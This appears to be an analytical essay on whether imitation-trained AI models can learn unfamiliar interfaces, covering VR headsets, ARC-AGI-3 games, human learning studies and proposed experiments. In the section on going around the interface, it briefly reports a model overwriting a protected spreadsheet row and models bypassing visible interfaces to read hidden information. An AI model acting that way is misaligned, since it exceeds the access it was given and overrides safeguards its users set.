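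VRScout shows that an imitator can control a headset's position and movement directly, at full speed, once it has hours of demonstrations of the game it is playing. It also shows that a small network can do little with fewer demonstrations. A larger model that can already interpret pictures and instructions might need far fewer, but the results don't cover games for which the imitator has no demonstrations.

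The opposite approach is to ask a model with broad knowledge what to do. *ComboBench* (2025) gave language models tasks from four VR games, such as taming a horse, and had them list the head and controller movements step by step. Without examples, even the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched the recorded sequence exactly in only about 2% of cases. Five worked examples in the prompt raised this to 11.7% according to one of the paper's tables and 5.6% according to another. These are old models, and they never saw the game respond. People given the same written input matched only 1.2%, so exact matching is a poor measure of whether anyone could play. The improvement with examples is more informative because it suggests the models could pick up some of a game's conventions in context, although the examples are still demonstrations.

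Some vision-language models already operate controls in simulated headset applications that no one has used before. *GenXR-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tests headset applications built by coding agents. Each agent lays out its application differently, so a fixed series of movements often won't work. The benchmark therefore uses a vision-language model to follow narrow instructions, such as finding and activating a particular control. The full test suite agreed with human experts 96.5% of the time, but it also uses scripted movements and direct checks of the software, so that figure isn't the model's success rate at using a headset. The instructions also tell the model what to look for, which leaves it less to discover.

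No published study seems to have tested an imitation-trained agent on a headset interface deliberately left out of its training. VRScout was trained by imitation, but it had been shown each game beforehand. GenXR-Bench tests agents on new applications, but those agents weren't trained by imitation alone, and it doesn't report their success as a test of learning. Even a clear failure in one of these studies would be hard to interpret, because the agent might have been able to learn the interface but acted too slowly or misjudged depth.

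### Going around the interface

An agent may not need to pinch or make other hand gestures to use a headset. If the headset accepts commands from other software, the agent can tell it to make a window 1.4 metres wide and attach it to the wall. The agent could also use an accessibility layer, where one exists, which describes a program's controls in text for screen readers and similar tools. Manufacturers that expect agents as customers could also build a separate interface for them.

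Agents are good at this. Permission to write code more than tripled Astra's score on the moving games. In the keyboard game, it wrote a script that found each moving key by its appearance and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. *ControlAnything* (2026) describes a coding agent for the Meta Quest 3 that connects the headset to physical devices it has no software for. When the wearer asks to control a device, the agent writes the connection and a set of virtual controls on the spot. In one session it got nine of ten requests ready for use, in a median time of 32.5 seconds. (That measures whether the controls were ready, and a study with first-time wearers was still to come.)

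Aggarwal and Welleck also compared screen controls with text commands for the same operations in their four programs. The scores were within four points of each other, and screen controls scored higher in two of the four programs. The researchers see screens and commands as two kinds of digital interface, and think a capable agent should manage either.

This is a good solution for someone who only wants the window on the wall. But it doesn't show that the agent can learn to use gaze and pinches, because it replaces the new interface with one that the agent's training covers well. An agent that writes the commands itself deserves more credit than one that gets them from a programmer, since it is applying a skill it already has to a new device. It then needs documentation or some way of experimenting, and it can run into the same difficulties when writing code. In GenXR-Bench, the best coding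 agent got 50.9% of tasks right. Errors in converting between spatial coordinates appeared in 64.4% of failed runs, and confusion between the ways an application can use two hands appeared in 34.5%.

The difference matters when the agent has no access to the software's internals. *Harnessing Large Language Model for Virtual Reality Exploration Testing* (2025) notes that many automated methods for VR require such access or extra work to fit their framework. It adds that these methods are hard to apply widely because there are more than six major headset brands and five software engines. An agent that could use a headset the way a person does wouldn't need a separate connection for each brand and engine.

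A test of an interface can miss faults if the AI uses direct commands instead of gestures. For example, a direct command will resize a window even if its corner is too small for anyone to pinch. *VRExplorer* (2026) criticises an existing VR testing tool because it can only "click" on objects, which leaves out other actions such as grabbing and throwing.

A visible interface often has rules that the underlying files don't enforce. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their tasks, sometimes reading information that the program had hidden. On a headset used at home, that information could include a map of the rooms, so the owner may prefer an agent that has to use the menus.

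## Games whose rules must be discovered by playing

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, the player has to find out what the controls do, how the game responds and what counts as winning. An agent asked to pin a headset window to the wall is at least told the goal. Each game is in effect a small new interface, and the Foundation keeps most of them secret so that developers can't train on them. This makes ARC-AGI-3 a cleaner test of learning something unfamiliar than ordinary office software.

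### A grid, a few keys and no manual

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The grid doesn't change until the player acts. The controls are some or all of five keys, an undo command and cell selection. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the benchmark, the prompt tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply, but nothing about the particular game.

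*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game, ls20, in which the player carries a symbol to a target that the symbol must match. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. First-time players have to work all this out by pressing keys and watching the grid.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels add rules or combine earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. As a check, they looked at whether one program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

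ARC Prize has made 25 of the 135 games public. It tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and reserves the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and were designed to share few rules with the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less.

### Scoring against first-time players

The Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. It dropped games that didn't meet this standard. A typical person doesn't finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

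The baseline for each level comes from the people who completed it on their first encounter with the game. The Foundation ranks them by the number of actions they used and takes the one in the middle (or the slower of the middle two). If that person used h actions and the agent used a, the agent's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the person needed 20 actions and the agent needed 40. The ratio is 0.5, and squaring it gives the agent a score of 25%. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline, so an agent that hadn't finished this level after 100 actions would score nothing for it and couldn't go on to the next.

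Later levels count for more. In the paper's example of a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, making 15 in all. An agent that matched the baseline on levels 1 and 2, took 40 actions instead of 20 on level 3, and got stuck on level 4 would score

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 6/15, or 40%. The overall result is the average across games.

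### From below 1% to nearly 100%

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the best of the four commercial models tested at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, gives lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 later that month.

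On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model each grid, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. One score used ARC Prize's own minimal harness, called the Standard harness. The other used the Provider Adapter, which uses memory features built by the model's developer.

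| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not given |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not given |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
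| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The December figures come from a short news article, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), so they are less certain than the results ARC Prize published itself. TNW points out that many outlets, itself included, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement in two months.

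The score counts actions in the game but does not count computation. Astra learned from less experience than people needed, but its best run in the Standard harness cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

### What the model can remember between moves

Astra had the same fixed weights in both harnesses, so what it could learn about a game depended on what each harness kept in the model's context.

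The Standard harness carries the model's visible replies over to the next turn, so the model can write notes to itself, but it discards the private reasoning the model produces before each reply. OpenAI's investigation in July found that Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move, from a record of past moves and brief notes without the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid contains 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history has room for only about 42 grids, while some levels take a person about 50 actions.

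The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between moves. When the conversation gets too long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. OpenAI tried both features on the 25 public games, and Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding that its model's original score was too low, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a similar effect.

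Astra's scores at different reasoning effort settings also suggest that memory was the main difficulty in the Standard harness. Astra scored 35.2% with the setting at "none" and 17.5% at "low". This may be because, without private reasoning, it did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. In the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

ARC Prize still prefers the Standard harness for comparing models, partly because a harness can contain human help. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection because it preserves the model's reasoning and contains no game strategies.

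### Mistaking new games for old ones

In May, ARC Prize analyzed 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the models often mistook an unfamiliar game for a familiar one, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong. GPT-5.5, for example, treated ls20 as Breakout. In these cases, something on the grid looked like part of a known game, and the model wasted its actions testing that game's rules. Interpolation failed because the new game looked like the old one but worked differently.

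The models also noticed what individual keys did but didn't combine those facts. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth action that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that to reproduce the target pattern, it should turn the container the right way and then dip it.

Even winning a level didn't always mean that the model had learned the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake. (GPT-5.5's reasoning came from separate runs, because it wasn't available in the scored ones. AI tools also did much of the first analysis, which a person then checked.)

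By September, Astra was keeping much more precise notes. In a game called s5i5, it numbered each moving part by colour and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Another note listed the grid position of each operation's control. This shorthand doesn't depend on the game resembling a known one, and it takes up little of the limited memory. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average.

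The notation may not explain the improvement. ARC Prize had seen similar but less precise notes from other models, and it didn't test Astra without notes. Better notes could also result from understanding the game better.

### Writing the rules as a program

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the form of the notes matters. Their harness, Schema, has a model write what it has learned as a working program instead of prose. The program takes the current grid, an action and its own record of hidden facts, such as remaining energy, and predicts the next grid.

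Schema then replays every action taken so far and reports any prediction that doesn't match what happened. The model revises the program and checks it against the whole history again, so a change that fixes one error can't introduce another unnoticed. Once the program is good enough, the model can use it to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, without using any real actions. Schema carries out the plan one step at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction. In ls20, for example, the program might predict that the symbol will stay orange after touching a marker. If the symbol turns blue instead, the mismatch reveals a rule about colour that the model can add to the program.

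On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, a general coding tool that also lets it keep notes and run programs. With Schema it scored 99.2%. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 45.4% to 86.1%.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten games where people had needed the most actions. The full version scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with prose reduced this to 58.8%, and removing the check against past actions reduced it to 62.3%. The largest drop, to 52.4%, came when the model no longer stopped after a wrong prediction. In one level of ls20, the model assumed it could reuse refuelling stations, carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that this was wrong, and ran out of energy. Much of Schema's benefit therefore comes from noticing mistakes promptly, which a controller in a new vehicle would also need to do.

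Programs can also preserve what the model learns for far longer than a few minutes of play. In MazeBench, a game with 256 connected rooms, GPT-6 Astra used Schema to learn that the player slides on ice until something stops it or it reaches ordinary ground. About 25,000 actions later, after at least 20 rounds of compaction, it applied the rule to a new ice maze and planned a 38-action route that worked exactly as predicted. A system with frozen weights can evidently still keep and reuse new knowledge. But each rule seems simple enough to state in a sentence or two, so this is weak evidence that a system could do the same with knowledge as layered as linear algebra.

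Schema has a language model learn an unfamiliar interface by writing, testing and correcting a program, a task language models have practised extensively. Its designers supplied the method of checking predictions against evidence, but the model still had to discover the rules, and ARC Prize found that Astra did something similar in another harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route-finding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and made a tool that compared its predictions with what happened.

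### How people learn the same games

For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games. They analysed 144 successful attempts by 64 people, totalling 136,876 actions, and compared them with published records from AI models. The table compares the human attempts with 119 successful ones by models using Schema and two other harnesses.

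| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that included an analogy with something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Attempts that included a rough description of a rule, without exact details | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Information-seeking actions that explored without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Wrong conclusions later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |

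Among successful players, people and models compared the games to familiar ones about equally often. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. One model noticed that a game resembled peg solitaire. In the earlier failures with Tetris and Breakout, the models went wrong because they kept acting on a comparison after evidence from the game contradicted it. Those failures therefore don't show that a model should avoid using what it already knows.

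People pressed something just to see what would happen more often than the models did, and they could act on a vague rule, such as "the enemy follows me", without knowing its exact timing. The models wrote down more precise rules. This difference may partly reflect how the rules were expressed, since people don't voice every thought and a program has to be exact. GPT-5.6 Sol also did much of the labelling, although people checked samples of it. Comparing speeds would be unfair because the instructions asked people to explain their thoughts in detail rather than finish quickly.

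Unlike most driving logs, these recordings show the mistakes and corrections people make while getting used to controls they have never seen. They are demonstrations of learning, though 144 attempts would be very little to train on.

### A sequel released after the training data

OpenAI also cites Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game. It came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge cutoff, so Sol couldn't have learned from guides to the finished game. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, showed Sol beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

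But Slay the Spire 2 has the same goal, basic controls and most of the same design as the first game, which Sol had also beaten. In both, the player climbs a tower along branching paths, collects cards and spends a limited supply of energy to play them in turn-based fights. The player can see what each enemy intends to do next. Three of the original characters return with many of their cards, and each card's effect is written on it in English. The new cards, enemies and characters still require some adjustment, and good play depends on how cards work together.

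The sequel is therefore like a new model of car that has some unfamiliar equipment and comes with a manual. Given its release date, Sol cannot have memorised solutions to it, but could have interpolated from the first game. A single demonstration also doesn't show how often Sol would win. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are better evidence of learning new rules, although they are much simpler to play.

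### Crediting imitation or practice

Astra learned private games while playing them and usually needed fewer actions than people did, which contradicts the claim that a model with frozen weights can't learn an unfamiliar interface. These results don't necessarily refute Byrnes's argument about frozen weights, because he is concerned with understanding that takes weeks or years to build, and the median human attempt at one of these games lasted 7.4 minutes.

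The results don't show that imitation was enough, because Astra's training also included RL. Text contains many accounts of people exploring, guessing and correcting themselves, so a model might learn to do the same by imitating them. RL could also have taught it these habits by rewarding them when they led to a correct answer. We can't determine how much each contributed from the finished model's score.

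ARC-AGI-1, an older test, provides some evidence for RL. The solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of grids and apply it to another grid. According to the Foundation's paper, even the latest base models did poorly on it in March 2026, while reasoning models had been doing much better since OpenAI's o1 and o3. Developers train reasoning models with RL, so this gap fits the idea that text prediction alone isn't enough. But reasoning models also write long chains of thought before answering, so comparing them with base models that answer at once doesn't separate the effect of RL from the effect of more thinking time.

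RL may also have given a model practice at very similar games. The paper describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times could cover most kinds of puzzle in a test. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the correct code for the colours in ARC puzzles even though the prompt didn't mention the code or the benchmark.

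If Astra had practised on thousands of small grid games, it would face a private ARC-AGI-3 game much as RAPTOR's controller faced a new quadrotor. Astra would still have to learn the game's rules during play, but it would have practised learning the rules of similar games. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI trained Astra this way. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data end before the benchmark's public release have scored at most 30% in the official harness. This could mean that later models benefited from published games and discussions, or simply that they are better.

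The method of inventing and solving puzzles also blurs the distinction between imitation and RL, because the model copies recorded reasoning, but only from its own successful attempts.

To separate the contributions, a developer could compare several versions of one model that share the same pretraining:

- one with no further training;
- one fine-tuned only on recordings of people learning other games;
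- one trained by RL on mathematics and programming, but not games;
- one trained by RL on games as well.

Each version would play the same unseen games with the same harness and the same limits on actions and thinking. If the version trained on human recordings learned the games about as well as the others, imitation would be enough for this kind of interface. If only the version that had practised on games did well, that practice would explain most of its success. If the version trained on mathematics and programming did well, that would suggest that RL teaches more general habits of investigation.

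The version with no further training might fail only because it doesn't reply with valid moves. A few examples of correctly formatted replies from an unrelated game would reduce that problem. The recordings would also have to come from people, because a model that imitated Astra's attempts would be copying a learner that RL had helped to create. Recent web text also contains a lot of writing by such models, so a strict test would need to exclude that writing from the pretraining data.

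Outsiders can't run this comparison on Astra, but they may be able to run a similar one on the winning systems from ARC Prize's competition, by retraining them with parts of the training removed. Faisal says that all the winning systems are open source and run offline, and that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December with 72.56%. The runner-up was 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. These systems are purpose-built, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains, so they are less useful for finding out what a general model can do.

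### What the games leave out

An ARC-AGI-3 player has at most seven kinds of command. A key press is always exact, so the small errors that build up in steering don't arise. Learning what a key does also doesn't require the fine control needed to keep a van in its lane or pinch the corner of a virtual window.

The games don't advance until the player acts, however long it thinks. Astra struggled with controls that kept moving while it thought, so its success in these games doesn't mean that it could learn to drive at the speed of traffic.

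Every action also has the same effect in the same situation, so one careful observation can establish what a key does, and a program can reproduce the game exactly. A van's brakes respond differently on wet roads, on hills and as they heat up, so the controller would need repeated measurements and a way to allow for uncertainty.

A mistake in these games does little more than use up actions. Some games have an undo command, and the Foundation let its human testers restart a level at any time. Much of what players learn comes from trying something and seeing it fail. The van's controller could test the brakes gently in an empty car park, but it couldn't safely learn how the van handles at its limits by losing control on a public road.

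## Experiments that could decide the question

Anyone testing an AI on a new device will want to know how quickly people learn to use it. People can be very fast, but their speed depends so much on what they already know that no single figure can serve as the human standard.

### How quickly people learn

In July 2022, visitors to a Royal Society exhibition in London tried the Third Thumb, a robotic thumb that straps onto the right hand on the side opposite the natural thumb. Pressing with the right foot pulls it across the palm, and pressing with the left pulls it towards the fingers. Pressing harder moves it further. Clode, Dowdall and colleagues tested 596 people aged 3 to 96 (*Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, 2024). Each person had up to a minute to get used to the Thumb while a researcher explained the task, then a minute to move as many objects as possible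 into a basket.

Four young children couldn't wear or control the device. Of the other 592 people, 579 (97.8%) used it successfully, with a median time of 3.5 seconds for a peg and 5.3 seconds for a foam shape. Ten of the 13 who failed moved the objects without using the Thumb, possibly because they misunderstood the instructions.

This is impressive for a body part that nobody is born with, but the test was easy. People succeeded if they moved objects with the Thumb, even if they did it badly. Everyone already knew how to pick up a peg, and pressing harder to get more movement is familiar from car pedals.

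Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such familiarity helps players. They built a small browser game in which the player collects a key and takes it to a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They changed the pictures or controls but kept the underlying layout, and gave each version to 120 new players. The players knew they had to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but not what the goal was.

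| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 minutes |
| Whole game turned on its side, so things fall sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects drawn misleadingly, such as enemies as coins | 6.1 minutes |
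| Empty space disguised and every platform a different colour | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks for objects, hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these visual clues hidden | 20 minutes |

The last figure may be too low, because many players gave up. On a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and an RL agent that began with no knowledge needed about 4 million. Removing the meaningful pictures roughly doubled the key presses people needed but made little difference to the agent. Much of the human advantage therefore came from what people knew before they started. An imitator trained on human recordings could inherit some of that knowledge, so a good first attempt at a device with familiar-looking parts may involve little learning.

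People can also be very slow to learn. Magnard, Macaulay and colleagues (2024), in *Initial development of skill with a reversed bicycle*, fitted a bicycle with a gear that turned the front wheel left when the rider turned the handlebar right. They told 20 people how the steering worked and showed them how to ride. Nobody could ride the bicycle by the end of the first day. By the eighth daily ten-minute session, ten people had ridden 20 metres and five had hardly improved. Four of those five had nevertheless become worse at riding an ordinary bicycle.

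*The right way to ride the wrong bike* points out that reversed steering is a trivial change of sign to a control engineer, yet one rider needed eight months of daily practice to learn it. A controller with a memory could in principle detect the change from a single movement. Reversing the arrow keys is also a change of sign, but it delayed Dubey's players by only about a minute, probably because a player can stop and think, whereas a cyclist has to correct a lean before the bicycle falls over.

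Other unfamiliar controls fall in between. *Distinct learning, retention, and generalization patterns in de novo learning* reports that people fully compensated for a mirror-reversed display within 90 attempts. In an online version, people who began by exploring worked out the reversal almost at once. In *De novo sensorimotor learning through reuse of movement components*, people steered a cursor by tensing one muscle in the right hand and another in the left shin, and their control improved over five days. Howard and Alvarez-Hidalgo (2026) note in *Task-relevant haptic feedback improves asymptotic performance in de novo arm control acquisition* that researchers know less about how people learn when the mapping and the dynamics are both new. Both would be new in the van with four independently turning wheels.

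### Rules for a fair test

A low score alone doesn't show why a model failed, so the designers have to decide in advance which part of the device is new. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses grid mazes to do this. Some mazes contained keys and doors matched by colour. Others contained a switch, drawn as a circle on the floor, that opened a gate elsewhere. Both mechanisms used the same "toggle" command, and the instructions explained neither.

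Three vision-language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in only 6 of 150 attempts. They opened 15 doors, which suggests that they could find their way around at least some of the time, but they failed all 105 attempts that contained a switch. In 38 of those, the model stood on a working switch and could have opened the gate with one command. This suggests that the models failed to discover what the switch did, though trouble reading the images may have contributed. On a separate set of mazes, the same models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when a text description accompanied the picture, and in 5 of 45 without it.

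The designers also need to audit the training data, or they may count a familiar device as new. The audit should search for what a device does as well as what it is called. If the new vehicle is a hovercraft, recordings of air-hockey games or a spacecraft simulator could be closely related, because both involve objects that keep sliding. The designers have probably missed something if the model's very first commands already suit a randomly chosen device.

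Every participant, human or AI, should get the same amount of time, demonstrations and written instructions. Otherwise, an AI with no manual might lose to a person who had a researcher beside them. The time allowed must also be long enough. The 15 cyclists who improved markedly took nearly four days on average to show their first marked improvement, and some showed none until the eighth day. In the maze experiment, a program ended any attempt that went 30 steps without change, which happened in 139 of 150 cases. This saved money but gave a stuck model little time to recover.

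The kind of practice can matter as much as the amount. *Distinct Roles of Directional and Positional Experience in De Novo Visuomotor Learning* studied people learning an unfamiliar joystick. Practice in different directions helped them start their movements, but without practice at different positions they stopped less accurately. So an experiment shouldn't compare an AI that may only watch a device, or only drive it in a straight line, with people who may try anything.

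As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, researchers should compare three versions of one model. The first is a pure imitator, and the second is the same model after RL on other devices, both with frozen weights. The third is a copy of the imitator that updates its weights as it uses the new device.

The copy that updates its weights needs a score to learn from, so the other versions should see the score too. If all three fail, the device may be impossible to learn in the time allowed, and the result would be weak evidence about imitation. If only the frozen versions fail, the device can be learned in that time, so their failure needs another explanation.

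Finally, researchers should plot success against experience. One controller might complete 60% of its journeys throughout a 30-minute test, while another improves steadily from 10% to 90%. The first would have the higher average, 60% compared with 50%, despite learning nothing. A further trial could erase each controller's memory every few seconds. If a frozen imitator does just as well without its memory, it was relying on interpolation.

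### A vehicle that gets stranger in stages

Of the three designs below, only the one for language models builds on a published proposal. The vehicle and headset tests are sketches that follow the rules above, and the predictions for them are guesses about what each side would say.

The vehicle test first adapts RAPTOR's training to the road by having an imitator with a memory learn from expert drivers of a thousand simulated vehicles. A program then randomly generates new vehicles in three stages, and the imitator gets 30 minutes with each in an empty simulated car park before driving a set course.

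The first stage changes only the vehicle's parameters, such as weight, wheelbase and braking strength. Some values lie inside the training range and some outside it, where RAPTOR's controller was less accurate.

The second stage keeps the same vehicles but scrambles their controls. Suppose the old commands are s for steering and t for throttle. A scrambled car might set its steering to (t − s)/2 and its throttle to (t + s)/2. If a controller sends the old commands for driving straight at half throttle, the car runs at quarter throttle with its wheels turned a quarter of the way to their limit.

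The physics change in the third stage. A car travelling at 10 metres per second can go round a right-angle bend with a 20-metre radius in about 3 seconds, because its tyres push it sideways. A hovercraft has no such grip, so it has to use its fan to cancel its forward speed and build up the same speed sideways, a change in velocity of 14 metres per second. If the fan can accelerate it at 2 m/s², that takes about 7 seconds, so it has to begin well before the bend.

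These stages roughly match three approaches distinguished in *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*: altering an existing controller, giving an existing controller false goals, and building a new one. A driver might handle the first stage by braking earlier, and some scrambled controls by aiming left to go right. Neither method would enable a car driver to pilot a hovercraft.

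Someone who believes that imitation is enough should expect the frozen imitator to improve in all three stages, though more slowly in the later ones. A sceptic should expect quick success in the first stage, perhaps a little progress in the second and none in the third. Success in the first stage would therefore change neither person's mind. The believer should reconsider if the frozen imitator does not improve with scrambled cars and hovercraft while the copy that updates its weights learns to control them from the same experience. The sceptic should reconsider if the frozen imitator learns to control most of the hovercraft and loses that ability when researchers erase its memory.

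But Byrnes could accept even that result, since a hovercraft pilot needs only a few new ideas. The vehicle test mainly challenges the view that imitators can't adapt at all.

### Gestures chosen at random

In the headset test, an imitator learns from recordings of people using ordinary gestures. After training ends, a program randomly assigns eight gestures to eight effects, such as grabbing, resizing and pinning a window, in one of 40,320 possible ways. On average, one gesture keeps its usual effect, so an agent that relies on habit would be right about an eighth of the time.

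A careful learner needs at most seven tries to work out the whole assignment, because the eighth gesture must have the remaining effect. This gives researchers an ideal learning curve to compare with those of people and machines. A harder version could make a gesture's effect depend on earlier gestures. A pinch might grab a window after a fist but delete it after an open palm, so the learner would have to discover the modes before it could understand the pinches.

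The agent takes the test with a manual on some headsets and without one on others. The program should pause while the agent thinks, since slow responses explain many of GPT-6 Astra's failures with moving controls. The agent should also pass the test with ordinary gestures first. Otherwise, it might fail just because it can't judge depth or form a pinch.

There is already some evidence that imitation can make an agent worse at following a manual. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the available actions in text-based tasks but still described in the prompt what each one did. In a simulated online shop, AgentLM-14b, a model fine-tuned on recorded sessions, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with similar names and 3.1 with meaningless symbols. The fine-tuned agents sometimes kept using the old names.

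General models mostly coped, and GPT-3.5's score in the same shop rose. GPT-5 mini was an exception, falling from 36.2 to 1.3 with the symbols. Narrow training on one interface therefore seems to be more of a problem than imitation itself, since GPT-3.5 had also learned mostly by predicting text. Fine-tuned agents also kept much of their advantage in some other tasks.

On the headset, a sceptic would expect the imitator to keep pinching to grab, whatever the manual says. A believer would expect it to follow the manual almost immediately or, if it had no manual, to try each gesture and remember the results. Success only with the manual would be useful to a customer, but it would show only that the agent can follow written rules, not discover them. Guruprasad and colleagues' maze results suggest that even a manual may not help much, since explaining every mechanism produced 25 solutions out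 of 45, compared with 27 without the explanation.

Sceptics should change their minds if the frozen imitator comes close to the ideal curve on new assignments without a manual, especially on headsets with modes. Believers should change their minds if the imitator handles ordinary gestures well but keeps repeating them on a scrambled headset, while the version with RL explores and succeeds. That would suggest that the imitator hasn't learned to investigate, and that practice can teach it to.

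### A language model with one subject missing

The published proposal is Byrnes's thought experiment, in which a model trained without linear algebra is given textbooks on the subject. He has also said that adding the digitised notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, two nineteenth-century pioneers of the subject, wouldn't help. That claim makes the notes worth adding, because they are the closest thing to recordings of people learning linear algebra when nobody could teach it to them.

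A second model, the twin, would keep linear algebra in its training data. The two models' training data should otherwise differ as little as possible, unlike that of talkie and its twin, which differed in almost everything. This is difficult because matrices appear in statistics, physics, computer graphics and economics, and removing all the text that uses them could weaken a model's mathematics generally. The designers could compensate by removing an equal amount of unrelated technical text from the twin's training data.

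Researchers could also run a smaller version of the experiment with a technology that touches fewer subjects, such as Git, a program that records successive versions of a software project. They would remove every mention of Git and similar programs from the training data, then give the model the manual and a computer to practise on. Comparing the results with those for linear algebra would help separate learning an unfamiliar tool from learning many ideas that build on one another.

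Suppose A is the model's score without the books, B is its score with them, and T is the twin's score with the same books. The share of the gap that the model has closed is

g = (B − A) / (T − A)

If the model scores 10% without the books and 45% with them, and the twin scores 80%, then g is 0.5. Researchers should calculate g separately for questions whose answers are in the books and questions that require developing the books' ideas. They should also plot g against the amount of reading and note-taking, because a model that keeps learning should continue to improve.

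Byrnes predicts that models will fail the harder questions. Alex, the commenter who defended written notes, agrees that current models would fail but thinks it plausible that larger ones would succeed. One model's failure therefore wouldn't settle their disagreement. The experiment needs several models of increasing size, and it is expensive because each model and its twin must learn from scratch.

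If g stays near zero as the models grow, Alex should become less confident. He should become much less confident if the same models learn the subject after further training on the same books, because that would rule out bad books as the explanation. Byrnes should change his mind if a frozen model, trained only to predict text, closes much of the gap on questions that need several layers of new concepts. If only models trained with RL do this, he would be wrong about frozen transformers but could still be right about imitation.

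### Counting devices instead of attempts

Suppose an imitator learns 14 of 20 new devices, or 70%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a range of plausible success rates, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.7, n is 20, and z is 1.96, which gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. The imitator might therefore learn slightly under half of all such devices, or the great majority.

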